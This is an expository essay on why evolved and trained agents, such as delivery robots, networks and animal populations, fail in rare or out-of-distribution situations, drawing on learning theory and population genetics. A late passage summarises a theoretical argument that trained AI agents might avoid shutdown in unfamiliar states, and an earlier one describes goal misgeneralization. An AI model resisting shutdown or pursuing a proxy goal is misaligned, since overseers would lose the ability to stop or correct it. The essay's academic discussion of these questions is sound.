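# Why Evolved and Trained Agents Fail in Rare or Out-of-Distribution Situations

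## What makes a situation rare or out of distribution

An agent is anything that selects actions based on what it senses, such as an animal, a simulated creature or an AI model. Natural selection, evolutionary algorithms and machine learning all produce agents that do very well on average. But these agents can fail almost every time in a situation they rarely or never met during the process that shaped them. For example, a delivery robot that crosses busy roads all day may freeze in front of a goat. Explaining such failures requires understanding how the shaping process works and what "rarely or never met" means, which is harder to define than it seems.

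### How scores shape an agent

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, such as random settings for a small neural network that steers a simulated creature. The program scores each candidate on a set of trials, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Natural selection works similarly but without explicit scoring, as inherited variants become more common when their carriers leave more offspring. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "kerb" or "no kerb". A training program measures the model's errors and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, to reduce those errors. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward instead of the right answer, and the algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely.

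These processes have more in common than a loose analogy. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, wrote natural selection and the usual methods for training neural networks as cases of one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the agent's parameters, which are traits in an animal and weights in a network, and Δθ is their change in one step. The slope of performance, f, is how much the score would rise if each parameter moved a little. M sets how readily the parameters can move in each direction; in a population, it is the variation available to selection. The term b collects systematic influences such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot establish that animals and AI models fail alike. It does give a reason to ask the same question about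 both, because in each case change follows the slope of a score that comes only from situations the agent or its ancestors met.

Those situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution. The counterpart for evolved agents is the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", which Tooby and Cosmides (1990) described in *The Past Explains the Present* as a statistical composite of ancestral environments, "weighted by their frequency and fitness-consequences", rather than a particular place or period. Fitness consequences matter because a rare event that killed most of the animals it struck may have shaped a species more than a daily nuisance did. In reinforcement learning, a large reward can likewise give a rare event more influence than a common one.

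Some agents also partly determine their own training distribution. *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) notes that an agent that is often rewarded for one goal may keep pursuing it, and so fail to learn in which situations the other goals are rewarding.

Exposure count, the number of times an agent met a kind of situation in training, is easy to confuse with exposure share, the fraction of all training experience made up of that kind of situation. A share of 0.1% means ten encounters in 10,000 episodes but 200,000 in 200 million.

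### Four cases for a delivery robot

That last figure is realistic. Starship Technologies, whose robots carry food and parcels along pavements, has more than 3,000 of them in eight countries. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that they have made about 200 million road crossings. Suppose one of these robots learns to make deliveries in a single city.

A common situation for the robot is a crossing on a dry afternoon, with a few pedestrians waiting at the lights. A rare situation belongs to the same training distribution but occurs infrequently in it, such as a police officer directing traffic against the lights, which the robot has met a handful of times.

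A situation can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. A robot may have encountered snow and a police officer directing traffic, but never an officer directing traffic in snow. Chan and colleagues tested this kind of situation with a simulated agent that practised lifting all 50 objects in a playroom, but practised putting only the ten most common ones in a given place. To place a rarer object, the agent had to combine two things it had learned separately. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) classifies changes in a robot's situation by whether they alter what the robot sees, what its instructions mean or how it has to move. A wholly new object can alter all three.

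Finally, the robot may meet a kind of situation that never occurred in training, such as a drawbridge opening in front of it when its home city has no drawbridges.

A situation is out of distribution when it comes from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. The drawbridge qualifies, and so does the officer in the snow if training never included an officer and snow together. A distribution can also change when familiar things become more or less frequent. *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an example from Serve Robotics, which took its robots from Los Angeles to Miami Beach. The company had tuned their cautious routing to fast, crowded junctions, and it worked poorly in Miami Beach, where drivers cruise.

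*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model may predict badly on rare inputs that its finite training data represented poorly, even when the test and training distributions are identical. It also notes that researchers have no agreed, precise definition of out-of-distribution data and often leave the meaning implicit. The cases of interest are those where the test distribution bears some resemblance to the training distribution, since no model can generalize to a distribution completely unlike the one it was trained on (*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2024).

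### The label depends on the grouping

Whether a situation is rare or entirely new depends on how it is described, as the goat example shows. Lichtenberg reports that a Serve robot froze in front of a pet baby goat on a Los Angeles pavement. A co-founder of the company called it a "long tail problem", the long tail being the many kinds of event that each occur very seldom. The goat was probably new to the robot as a goat, at most uncommon as an animal on a pavement, and routine as an obstacle that might move, and nothing about the goat determines which description is right.

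Every situation is unique if it is described in enough detail. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines a geometric version of this idea by testing whether new examples lie inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of it. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the training set must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples before new points tend to fall inside the hull. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and an ordinary photograph has many thousands of dimensions. Even when photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, were described by only 30 numbers from a trained network's internal description, only about 1% of the test images fell inside the hull. Networks classify such images well, so being outside the hull, as nearly all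 new examples are, does not predict failure.

Whether a situation is out of distribution depends on which differences from the training data count. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then given a picture where that pixel is yellow. The rule "say cat for a cat" and the rule "say cat for a cat, but reverse the answer if the pixel is yellow" fit the training pictures equally well. The training data alone do not exclude the second rule, though nobody expects a practical system to adopt it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle earlier with an invented colour, "grue", which is green until some future date and blue afterwards. He observed that every green emerald seen so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue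 as that they are green.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem about rules that depend on only a few features. Such a rule, learned from enough examples, carries over to a new distribution if the new and training distributions agree on the features that the true rule uses and on those that the learned rule uses. The distributions can differ arbitrarily on all other features. This suggests grouping situations by the features that affect the right action and the agent's choice. Such grouping is difficult because we seldom know beforehand which features a trained agent has learned to use.

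Grouping data by a convenient label can therefore mislead experimenters. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of crystals after removing every material that contained a given chemical element or had a given symmetry. The models did well on most of the more than 700 tests, all of which were out of distribution by the usual standard. In 85% of the tests that left out a single element, one neural network explained over 95% of the variation in the energies it had to predict. It did badly mainly when the missing element was a nonmetal such as hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. Most of the supposedly new materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A model that describes elements by properties such as electronegativity can treat a missing element's compounds as intermediate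 between those of its neighbours in the periodic table.

An input can also be new even when its category is familiar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, counts a dog as out of distribution if its breed was missing from the training pictures, even though they included other dogs.

One proposal is to define "out of distribution" by the agent's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) mentions a definition on which a set of images is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This may suit an engineer who wants an alarm for falling performance, but it can't explain failure, because it counts situations as out of distribution only when the agent does badly in them. Anyone who claims that unfamiliarity causes a failure has to decide which situations count as unfamiliar before looking at the failures.

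### What an average leaves out

Suppose that a robot handles 99.9% of its road crossings at 99% success and the remaining 0.1%, the rare ones, at 20%. Its average is

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.9892,

or about 98.9%. Had it handled the rare crossings as well as the common ones, the average would have been 99%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. With these invented success rates, 200 million crossings would come out as follows.

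| Crossings | Number | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 199,800,000 | 99% | 1,998,000 |
| Rare | 200,000 | 20% | 160,000 |
| All | 200,000,000 | 98.9% | 2,158,000 |

The agent's tail performance is its score on the rare situations alone, which is 20% here. Raising it to 100% would improve the average about as much as raising the common success rate from 99% to 99.08%. A test on 1,000 crossings drawn at random would include one rare crossing on average, and more than a third of such tests would include none.

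The average success rate can also fall without any change in the agent. If the robot moves to a town where the same difficult crossings make up 10% of all crossings, its success rate drops to about 91%.

Chan and colleagues measured a real gap of this kind in simulation. They let the frequency of objects follow a Zipfian distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of rank:

p(x) = 1/(Z·x^α)

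Here x is the object's rank, α sets how steeply the probability falls, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Word frequencies in natural language follow a curve of this shape. An agent looked almost perfect when tested on objects at their training frequencies, but it did the right thing less than 60% of the time on the ten rarest of the 50 objects.

### Rival explanations of a failure

A low score in a rare situation does not show that rarity produced it. At least six explanations compete.

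- Too little exposure: the agent met the situation too seldom for its results there to shape what it does.
- Intrinsic difficulty: the situation is hard, and would stay hard for an agent that met it every day.
- Too little capacity: the agent's network or genome cannot store or compute enough to handle this situation as well as the common ones.
- Conflict with a habit: a response that works in common cases is wrong here, and the agent gives it anyway.
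- Missing information: the agent's senses do not pick up what it would need in order to act well.
- Deliberate trade-off: the designers accepted failure here because preventing it would have cost too much elsewhere.

Natural selection can produce a similar tradeoff without deliberation. More than one of these explanations can apply, and a single incident rarely shows which ones do. The robot that froze in front of the goat may have lacked a suitable response, or it may equally have been following a sensible instruction to stop whenever it cannot identify an obstacle. A bystander would see the same behavior in either case.

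On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot in Chicago drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) records the company's statement that all three of the robot's sensor systems missed the glass. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, includes the engineer Vijay Kumar's explanation that winter dirt makes such glass easier to detect and that a rainstorm makes it harder by washing the glass clean. These accounts suggest that the robot lacked information, and practice cannot help a robot react to something it cannot sense. The company then changed the software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Better preparation of this kind might have prevented the crash, because the robots could determine their location even when they could not detect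 the glass.

Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, hit a second Chicago shelter. The company said that the light was poor and that a remote human operator had chosen to steer through the shelter. In Miami, a train struck a Coco robot that had stalled on the tracks. Futurism's *On the Rails* quotes the company blaming a "rare hardware failure" and saying that its robots crossed those tracks several times a day. If so, the place was familiar and training didn't cause the failure. Apart from Kumar's point about dirty and clean glass, these explanations come from companies with a reputation to protect, and none was tested by experiment.

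### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

Failures also differ in whether the agent remains competent. Suppose a delivery robot's customers always waited at a building's main entrance during training, and then a customer orders lunch from a park bench. The robot might get stuck on the grass because it can't navigate there. Or it might drive safely to the nearest main entrance and wait, using all its skill to pursue a goal that only happened to match the customer's location during training.

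*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. One agent, trained to fetch a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level, still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere. The formal definition requires that the agent's reward be low and that its behaviour look more like that of an agent pursuing some reward than that of a device pursuing none.

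Such failures require a proxy, which is a cue or goal that coincides with success in training but not elsewhere. They also require training varied enough to produce skills that still work when the situation changes; otherwise the agent just acts incompetently. Langosco and colleagues give humans as an example, since evolution selected for reproduction but people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

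Tooby and Cosmides describe a more exact case. People tend to feel little sexual interest in those they spent their earliest years with. Among human ancestors these were mostly close relatives, so shared childhood was a reliable sign of kinship and the aversion prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and the same mechanism steered them away from suitable partners. By this account, the mechanism was working as it always had, but shared childhood no longer indicated kinship.

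The two kinds of failure look the same in a score, because the lunch doesn't arrive in either case, but they need different remedies. A robot that gets stuck on grass needs practice on grass. The robot waiting at the entrance needs deliveries in which the customer is standing somewhere else, because another million deliveries to main entrances would only reinforce its habit.

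## Why training neglects rare cases, according to learning theory

The simplest way for an agent to be unprepared for a situation is never to have met it. If a situation makes up a fraction p of all encounters, and one encounter does not affect the next, the agent meets it np times on average in n encounters. Each encounter is something else with probability 1 − p, so the chance of missing the situation every time is

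(1 − p)^n

Suppose a delivery robot trains on 10,000 road crossings. If an officer is directing traffic at one crossing in 1,000, the robot will meet one about ten times on average and is almost certain to meet at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the average falls to one encounter, and the robot has a 37% chance of having none. To be 95% sure of at least one encounter with a situation that occurs at a fraction p of crossings, the robot needs about 3/p crossings, or 30,000 at the lower rate.

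Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, turned this into a formula for an agent's total error. The model assumes that the agent handles a kind of situation correctly if it has met that kind at least once, and fails otherwise. Each kind then contributes its frequency multiplied by the chance that training missed it:

error = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

| Frequency of the situation | Average encounters in 10,000 crossings | Chance of no encounter | Expected failures per million later crossings |
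|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 9 |

The robot has probably already met the most frequent of these situations, and the least frequent seldom come up. After n crossings, the kinds of situation that individually add most to its error are those with a frequency near 1/n. More training lowers that frequency but doesn't eliminate the problem, because a long-tailed world always has rarer situations. If frequency falls with rank k as 1/k^(1+a), the error in Hutter's model shrinks only as n^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 1, the robot needs four times as many crossings to halve its error.

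Hutter's model treats every kind of situation as unrelated to the others, which is too pessimistic when situations share parts. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts it with a model in which a hierarchy of rules generates the data. In that model, performance depends on how many rules the learner can infer, so the learner can handle a combination it has never seen.

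### The value of a single example

Hutter's learner stores every example it sees. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a real learner must also memorize strange examples to reach the lowest possible error, even though any of them might be mislabelled or never recur.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles. A large data set of n examples will contain only one example of some subpopulations. Memorizing that example's label will probably help with later members of the subpopulation if its frequency is about 1/n, but is useless if the subpopulation is much rarer. With only one example, the learner can't tell which is the case. In a long-tailed distribution, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n together make up a substantial part of all cases, so the learner does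 best by memorizing both the useful examples and the useless ones.

By "memorize" Feldman means something measurable. A learner has memorized an example's label if it gives that label after training on the full data set, but would be unlikely to give it after training on the same data without the example. The theorem then puts a price on failing to fit the examples that appear once:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

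Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once among n samples. If α stands for an item's possible frequency and E for an average over those possibilities,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Feldman works this out for n = 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 items that follow a Zipfian distribution. About 17% of the samples are items that appear once, and the true frequency of these items averages about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these items is wrong nine times in ten. This raises its error by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the best achievable error of about 15%.

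The theorem assumes that the learner's answer on one example influences its answers on others from the same group. This is plausible for neural networks, and there is some evidence for it. In follow-up experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorized examples from standard image collections, and models trained on the remaining examples were significantly less accurate. Feldman also cites results from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. This training also adds noise, so the loss of memorization may not explain the whole gap. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports support from both image and language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical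 data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorizing rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

Feldman's result implies that a learner that ignores rare cases gets a worse average, which complicates any simple claim that optimizing an average makes an agent ignore them. If trained agents neglect rare cases they have met in training, something must keep them from the best achievable average.

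### Slow progress from a small share

One obstacle is the way that training algorithms use the average. They minimize the expected loss, where loss is a numerical penalty for error:

L(θ) = Σ pᵢℓᵢ(θ)

The algorithm adjusts the parameters θ using the gradient Σ pᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of experience that situation i makes up and ℓᵢ is the loss on that situation. A situation that makes up 0.1% of experience therefore has its gradient multiplied by 0.001. Rarity weakens natural selection on seldom-used traits in a similar way.

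The weighting slows learning on rare situations, but their share of the total gradient need not stay that small. As the agent masters the common cases, their losses shrink, and the rare cases make up more of the remaining loss. In the delivery-robot example, rare crossings were 0.1% of all crossings but 7% of the failures.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show how much with a deliberately simple case. Each kind of situation has one parameter of its own, which starts at the wrong value and should reach zero. Under plain gradient descent with step size α, the fraction of the initial error that remains after t steps is

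(1 − απ)^t

where π is the kind's frequency. With a step size of 1, a kind that makes up half the data is 99% corrected after seven steps. A kind that makes up a thousandth of the data needs about 4,600. Larger steps are no cure, because a step big enough for the rare kind would make the parameter for the common kind overshoot and become unstable.

The same thing happens in real networks. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images of each digit, so that common and rare classes each made up half the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam, a widely used algorithm that rescales the update for each parameter, made progress on both halves. Every training step used the whole data set, so the slow learning cannot have come from rare examples being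 missing from some steps.

Much of the handicap on rare cases therefore comes from the training algorithm. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced most of Adam's advantage with sign descent, which moves each parameter by a fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Multiplying a gradient by a small frequency doesn't change its sign, so in the simple case frequency doesn't affect the update. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that a newer algorithm, Muon, learns rare classes better than Adam does. No algorithm is best for every distribution, though. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that sign descent scales better than gradient descent as problems grow when frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of at most 1, but worse when frequencies fall more steeply.

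How fast a network learns an example depends on more than how often that example appears in training. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tracked four groups of 50 pictures each among 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks, with each group appearing equally often. When they trained the network at the largest step size that remained stable, it made faster progress on atypical and mislabelled pictures than after they cut the step size, and slower progress on typical and borderline ones.

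### Late or never

For any frequency above zero, (1 − απ)^t approaches zero as t grows. The weighting argument therefore predicts that a network with enough capacity will learn rare cases, but late. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found this delay in language models, which learn rare tokens (tokens are words or word fragments) substantially later than frequent ones.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, tracked the delay in a small network trained on 100 images each of two digits and ten images each of two others. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. When the researchers gave errors on rare digits a larger weight, in inverse proportion to frequency, the network improved on all four digits by step 70.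 In their simplified mathematical model, a class with 100 times as many examples is learned about ten times sooner, but weighted and unweighted training end in the same state.

If that holds generally, a small share of the gradient cannot explain why a fully trained agent fails. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, provided the best-known evidence that it often does. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the loss at ratios from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points.

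*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives an intuitive explanation for the simplest case, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. If such a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent with the usual loss functions approaches the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Giving an example a weight of 256 is equivalent to putting 256 copies of it in the same spot. The copies don't move the points nearest the boundary, so gradient descent still approaches the same boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading effect formally. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to schemes that keep changing the weights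 during training, for example to focus on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It proves that, for linear models and very wide networks, all such schemes end up close to unweighted training if they reach zero training error. Regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

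Wang and colleagues found a way around this result, which they attribute to the usual loss functions. In these, the penalty on a correctly classified example falls exponentially as the model grows more confident. With a penalty that falls more slowly, the weights continue to matter, and test accuracy in their experiments was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and the same kind of reweighting.

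The objection is right about large networks that train until they fit all their training data, but many agents stop training before then. Byrd and Lipton repeated their experiment with BERT, a language model that engineers typically adapt to a new task in three or four passes through the data. For the more extreme weights, the results took more than 100 passes to settle.

Reweighting is also a poor substitute for new examples. It raises the influence of the rare examples an agent already has, but 256 copies of one picture of a traffic officer give no information about other officers. When Byrd and Lipton removed cat or dog pictures from the training set, the network's predictions shifted towards the more numerous class, and weighting the loss did not shift them back. New examples may therefore change a network's predictions even when reweighting doesn't.

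### Room for only one rule

The objection also assumes that the network has enough capacity for everything. Suppose instead that a learner has room for one of two rules. The first reduces its error by 0.1 on every common case, and the second by 1.0 on every rare case. If rare cases make up a fraction p of the total, the second rule lowers the average error more only when

1.0 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

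which requires p to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. At 8%, the best use of the space is to store the common rule and fail on every rare case, even though the rare rule does ten times as much good whenever it applies. At 10% the best choice is the reverse. A small change in frequency produces a complete change in tail performance.

Longer training does not change this calculation, because it depends on the share of the agent's experience that the rare situation makes up, rather than on how many times the agent meets it. In the sampling and weighting arguments, by contrast, an agent that keeps meeting a rare situation eventually learns it.

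In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) developed the argument for language models that learn from a mixture of web text and a smaller set of facts. They compare the problem to packing a knapsack, where items differ in size and value and the goal is to fit in the most total value. The available space is the model's capacity M, in bits, and value is the reduction in average loss.

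Let r be the share of training data that comes from the fact collection and p the frequency of each fact within it. Storing one more bit of factual information lowers the average loss by rp. Let F(M) be the lowest loss that a model of capacity M can achieve on the web text. Spending the extra bit there lowers the average by (1 − r) times the slope −F′(M). The facts are worth storing only if

rp > (1 − r)(−F′(M))

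Web text offers diminishing returns, as a model learns its most useful patterns first. A small model still has valuable patterns left to store, so it should spend all its capacity on them and none on the facts, even if the whole fact collection would fit. Once the model is large enough for the next web pattern to be worth less than a fact, it should start storing facts. If the web loss falls with capacity as M^(−α), a regularity that researchers commonly observe, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is

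f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

With α = 0.3, doubling the capacity lets the model learn facts that are about 2.5 times rarer. The formula also implies that a model may learn more from a smaller collection of facts. Discarding half of the facts while keeping their total share of the data constant doubles the frequency of each remaining fact, which can lift them all above the threshold.

This derivation describes the best possible use of limited capacity, which actual training may not find, and it assumes that the facts have nothing in common with the web text. But it explains why Gu and colleagues' small model recalled almost none of a set of invented biographies even after training on each about 3,000 times. It is also compatible with Feldman's argument, because a learner with spare capacity should still memorize even its oddest examples, and only a learner without spare capacity should leave out whatever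 reduces its loss least per bit.

### When several rules fit the training data

A network with enough capacity and training time can fit every rare example in its training set and still fail on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour was correlated with gender, and blond men were the smallest group. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in training. In its worst group, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training pictures and 25.6% of new ones. The largest networks made no errors on the training pictures but misclassified more than 60% of new ones in the worst group, even though their average accuracy was better than the small network's.

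These large networks had learned the rare training examples, so late learning does not explain the failure. Sagawa and colleagues attribute it to the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when several fit the data equally well. They propose that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorizing few individual examples.

Their simulation had 3,000 training examples and a misleading cue that matched the right answer in 90% of them. A learner that followed the cue had to memorize the 300 exceptions. The features that determined the answer were so noisy that even the best rule based on them alone would misclassify about 16% of the examples, leaving about 480 to memorize. Following the cue therefore required less memorization, and the large models followed it. When the cue matched the answer in only half the examples, following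 it would have left 1,500 exceptions, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones. Replacing the cue with noise also removed the harm. Rarity caused these failures only in combination with a misleading cue, so they are examples of a conflict with a habit as much as of too little exposure.

The remedy that worked was to discard common examples until the groups were balanced. A large network trained this way on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small network trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Giving the rare examples extra weight had failed because a large network could fit them by memorizing them.

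Training penalizes a wrong rule somewhat when the data includes exceptions to it, but it can't penalize following a misleading cue in situations that never occur in training. Suppose there are 20 such situations, each with two possible actions. Then 2^20, or about a million, policies behave identically throughout training and differ only in these situations.

One way to model an agent's behaviour in states it never visited during training is to assume that training does not constrain it at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem based on this kind of assumption, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, about whether AI agents would let people switch them off. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a reward function, which gives a score to each state it might be in, and that it is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best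 behaviour in the states it visited during training.

The agent then reaches a new state in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to further unvisited states. Any learned reward function that makes shutdown the best choice can be altered by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to. Shutdown is then no longer the best choice if the agent values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones. The altered function fits the training record just as well, so the model assigns it the same probability. Adding more states that the agent can keep returning to creates more such functions, which can make the probability that the agent accepts shutdown arbitrarily small.

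Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who first comes across an unattended albino snake will not steal it, and the number of other things they could do with it hardly affects that prediction. Their experience with theft and other people's pets is enough to guide them. Thorstad argues that current AI models likewise learn to represent relevant features of situations and apply them to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad accepts that these models perform imperfectly outside the training distribution.

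The objection is right to reject equal likelihood, which would make any generalization to new situations a matter of luck. But it does not establish that the features an agent carries over are the right ones. Sagawa's large networks also applied a learned feature to new pictures, but it was the wrong one, gender. How an agent does in an unseen situation depends on which features it learned to rely on, and its training score may not reveal that if several features worked in training. For example, two delivery robots might stop at every railway crossing in their home city, one because it learned to stop for lowered barriers and the other because it learned to stop for trains. Only the first would stop at an open drawbridge, where the barriers are down but there is no train.

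## Why selection neglects rare conditions, according to population genetics

Natural selection also acts on an average: a gene spreads or disappears according to how its carriers do across all the situations they meet. Where droughts are rare, selection only weakly favors a gene that helps only in droughts. Populations also face two difficulties that ordinary trained networks do not: chance changes gene frequencies in every generation, and mutation keeps breaking genes that selection does not maintain.

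### Selection against luck

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportion by which one copy of a gene variant raises or lowers its carrier's expected number of offspring. A harmful variant with s = 0.001 lowers that number by one in a thousand. Genetic drift is random change in the frequencies of gene variants. It happens because some animals leave more young than others by luck, and because a parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene to each offspring. Drift is faster in small populations. Biologists express its speed as an effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as fast as the real one. Nₑ is usually smaller than the number of animals alive, for instance because a few males father most of the young.

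Suppose that half the gene copies in a population with an Nₑ of 10,000 are a helpful variant with s = 0.001. Selection raises the variant's frequency by about 0.025 percentage points per generation. Drift typically moves it fourteen times as far, by 0.35 points, but in a random direction. Selection's small steps add up while drift's partly cancel, so selection's total effect matches drift's after about 200 generations. If selection were twenty times weaker, this would take about 80,000 generations. Drift would usually make the variant universal or eliminate it well before then, after about 28,000 generations on average.

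This is why *Evolutionary Population Genetics* gives the rule of thumb that selection has almost no effect on a mutation whose selection coefficient (s) is much smaller than 1/Nₑ. Even above this threshold, chance matters. A new helpful mutation with s = 0.001 has only about a 2s, or 0.2%, chance of spreading through the population, a standard result that Discover's *Selection in structured populations* illustrates.

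### A gene that everyone carries and few use

In 2010 Van Dyken and Michael Wade modelled a gene that every individual carries and passes on but that has an effect in, or is expressed by, only a fraction φ of them. Selection can act on the gene only in that fraction, so a variant that changes fitness by s when expressed spreads or declines roughly as if it changed fitness by only φs. A helpful mutation's chance of spreading therefore drops from 2s to 2φs. Similarly, in machine learning, a situation's contribution to the gradient shrinks as the situation becomes rarer.

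Harmful mutations accumulate for the same reason. Let u be the chance that mutation breaks a working copy of the gene in one generation. Selection removes broken copies at a rate of φs, so their frequency q settles where the two processes balance:

q = u/(φs)

Halving φ doubles the frequency of broken copies. The cost to the average individual, however, does not change. University of Utah's *Genetic load* (2024), a set of lecture notes, derives the usual result for genes that everyone expresses: the average loss of fitness is 2u, whatever the value of s, because milder mutations become more common in exact proportion to their mildness. The same cancellation works for φ. An individual that needs the gene has two copies, so it loses on average

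2qs = 2u/φ

Only a fraction φ of individuals suffer this loss, so the population's average loss is φ × 2u/φ = 2u. Broken copies of a rarely used gene therefore lower average fitness no more than broken copies of a constantly used one, but the individuals that depend on the gene lose more fitness the rarer they are. Suppose that u is one in 100,000 and that 500 such genes help an animal survive a drought. If every animal needed all of them, broken copies would lower fitness by about 1%. If only 5% of animals needed them, those animals would lose about 18% of their fitness, and drift would add to that loss.

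The table below uses the same mutation rate, with s = 0.001 and Nₑ = 10,000. The last column comes from the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula for the chance that a new mutation takes over a population.

| Share of individuals expressing the gene (φ) | Effective selection (φs) | Broken copies, without drift | Chance that a new harmful mutation takes over, relative to one with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
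| 100% | 0.001 | 1% | practically zero |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.00005 | 20% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 100% | 81% |

With the threshold at 1/Nₑ, drift starts to dominate when φ falls below 10%. Biologists often use 1/(2Nₑ) instead, which puts the boundary at 5%. The change is gradual, and at 5% a harmful mutation already has nearly a third of a neutral mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population.

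The threshold for drift depends on how many individuals in each generation need the gene. In this example the threshold is 5%, or 500 animals. In a population ten times as large, it would be 0.5%, which is still 500 animals. A larger population does not protect the gene against mutation, because the formula for q does not include population size. At a φ of 1%, mutation breaks copies as fast as selection can remove them, and the gene would decay even in an infinite population. Even a very large number of past droughts would not preserve the gene if droughts made up too small a share of the population's experience.

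Van Dyken and Wade's simulations supported their approximations over most of the range they examined. As φ falls, selection stops acting on more and more positions in a gene's DNA, and eventually the gene can become a pseudogene, which no longer works. Genomes show some signs of this process. For instance, *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* reports extra variation in genes the organism uses only under some conditions.

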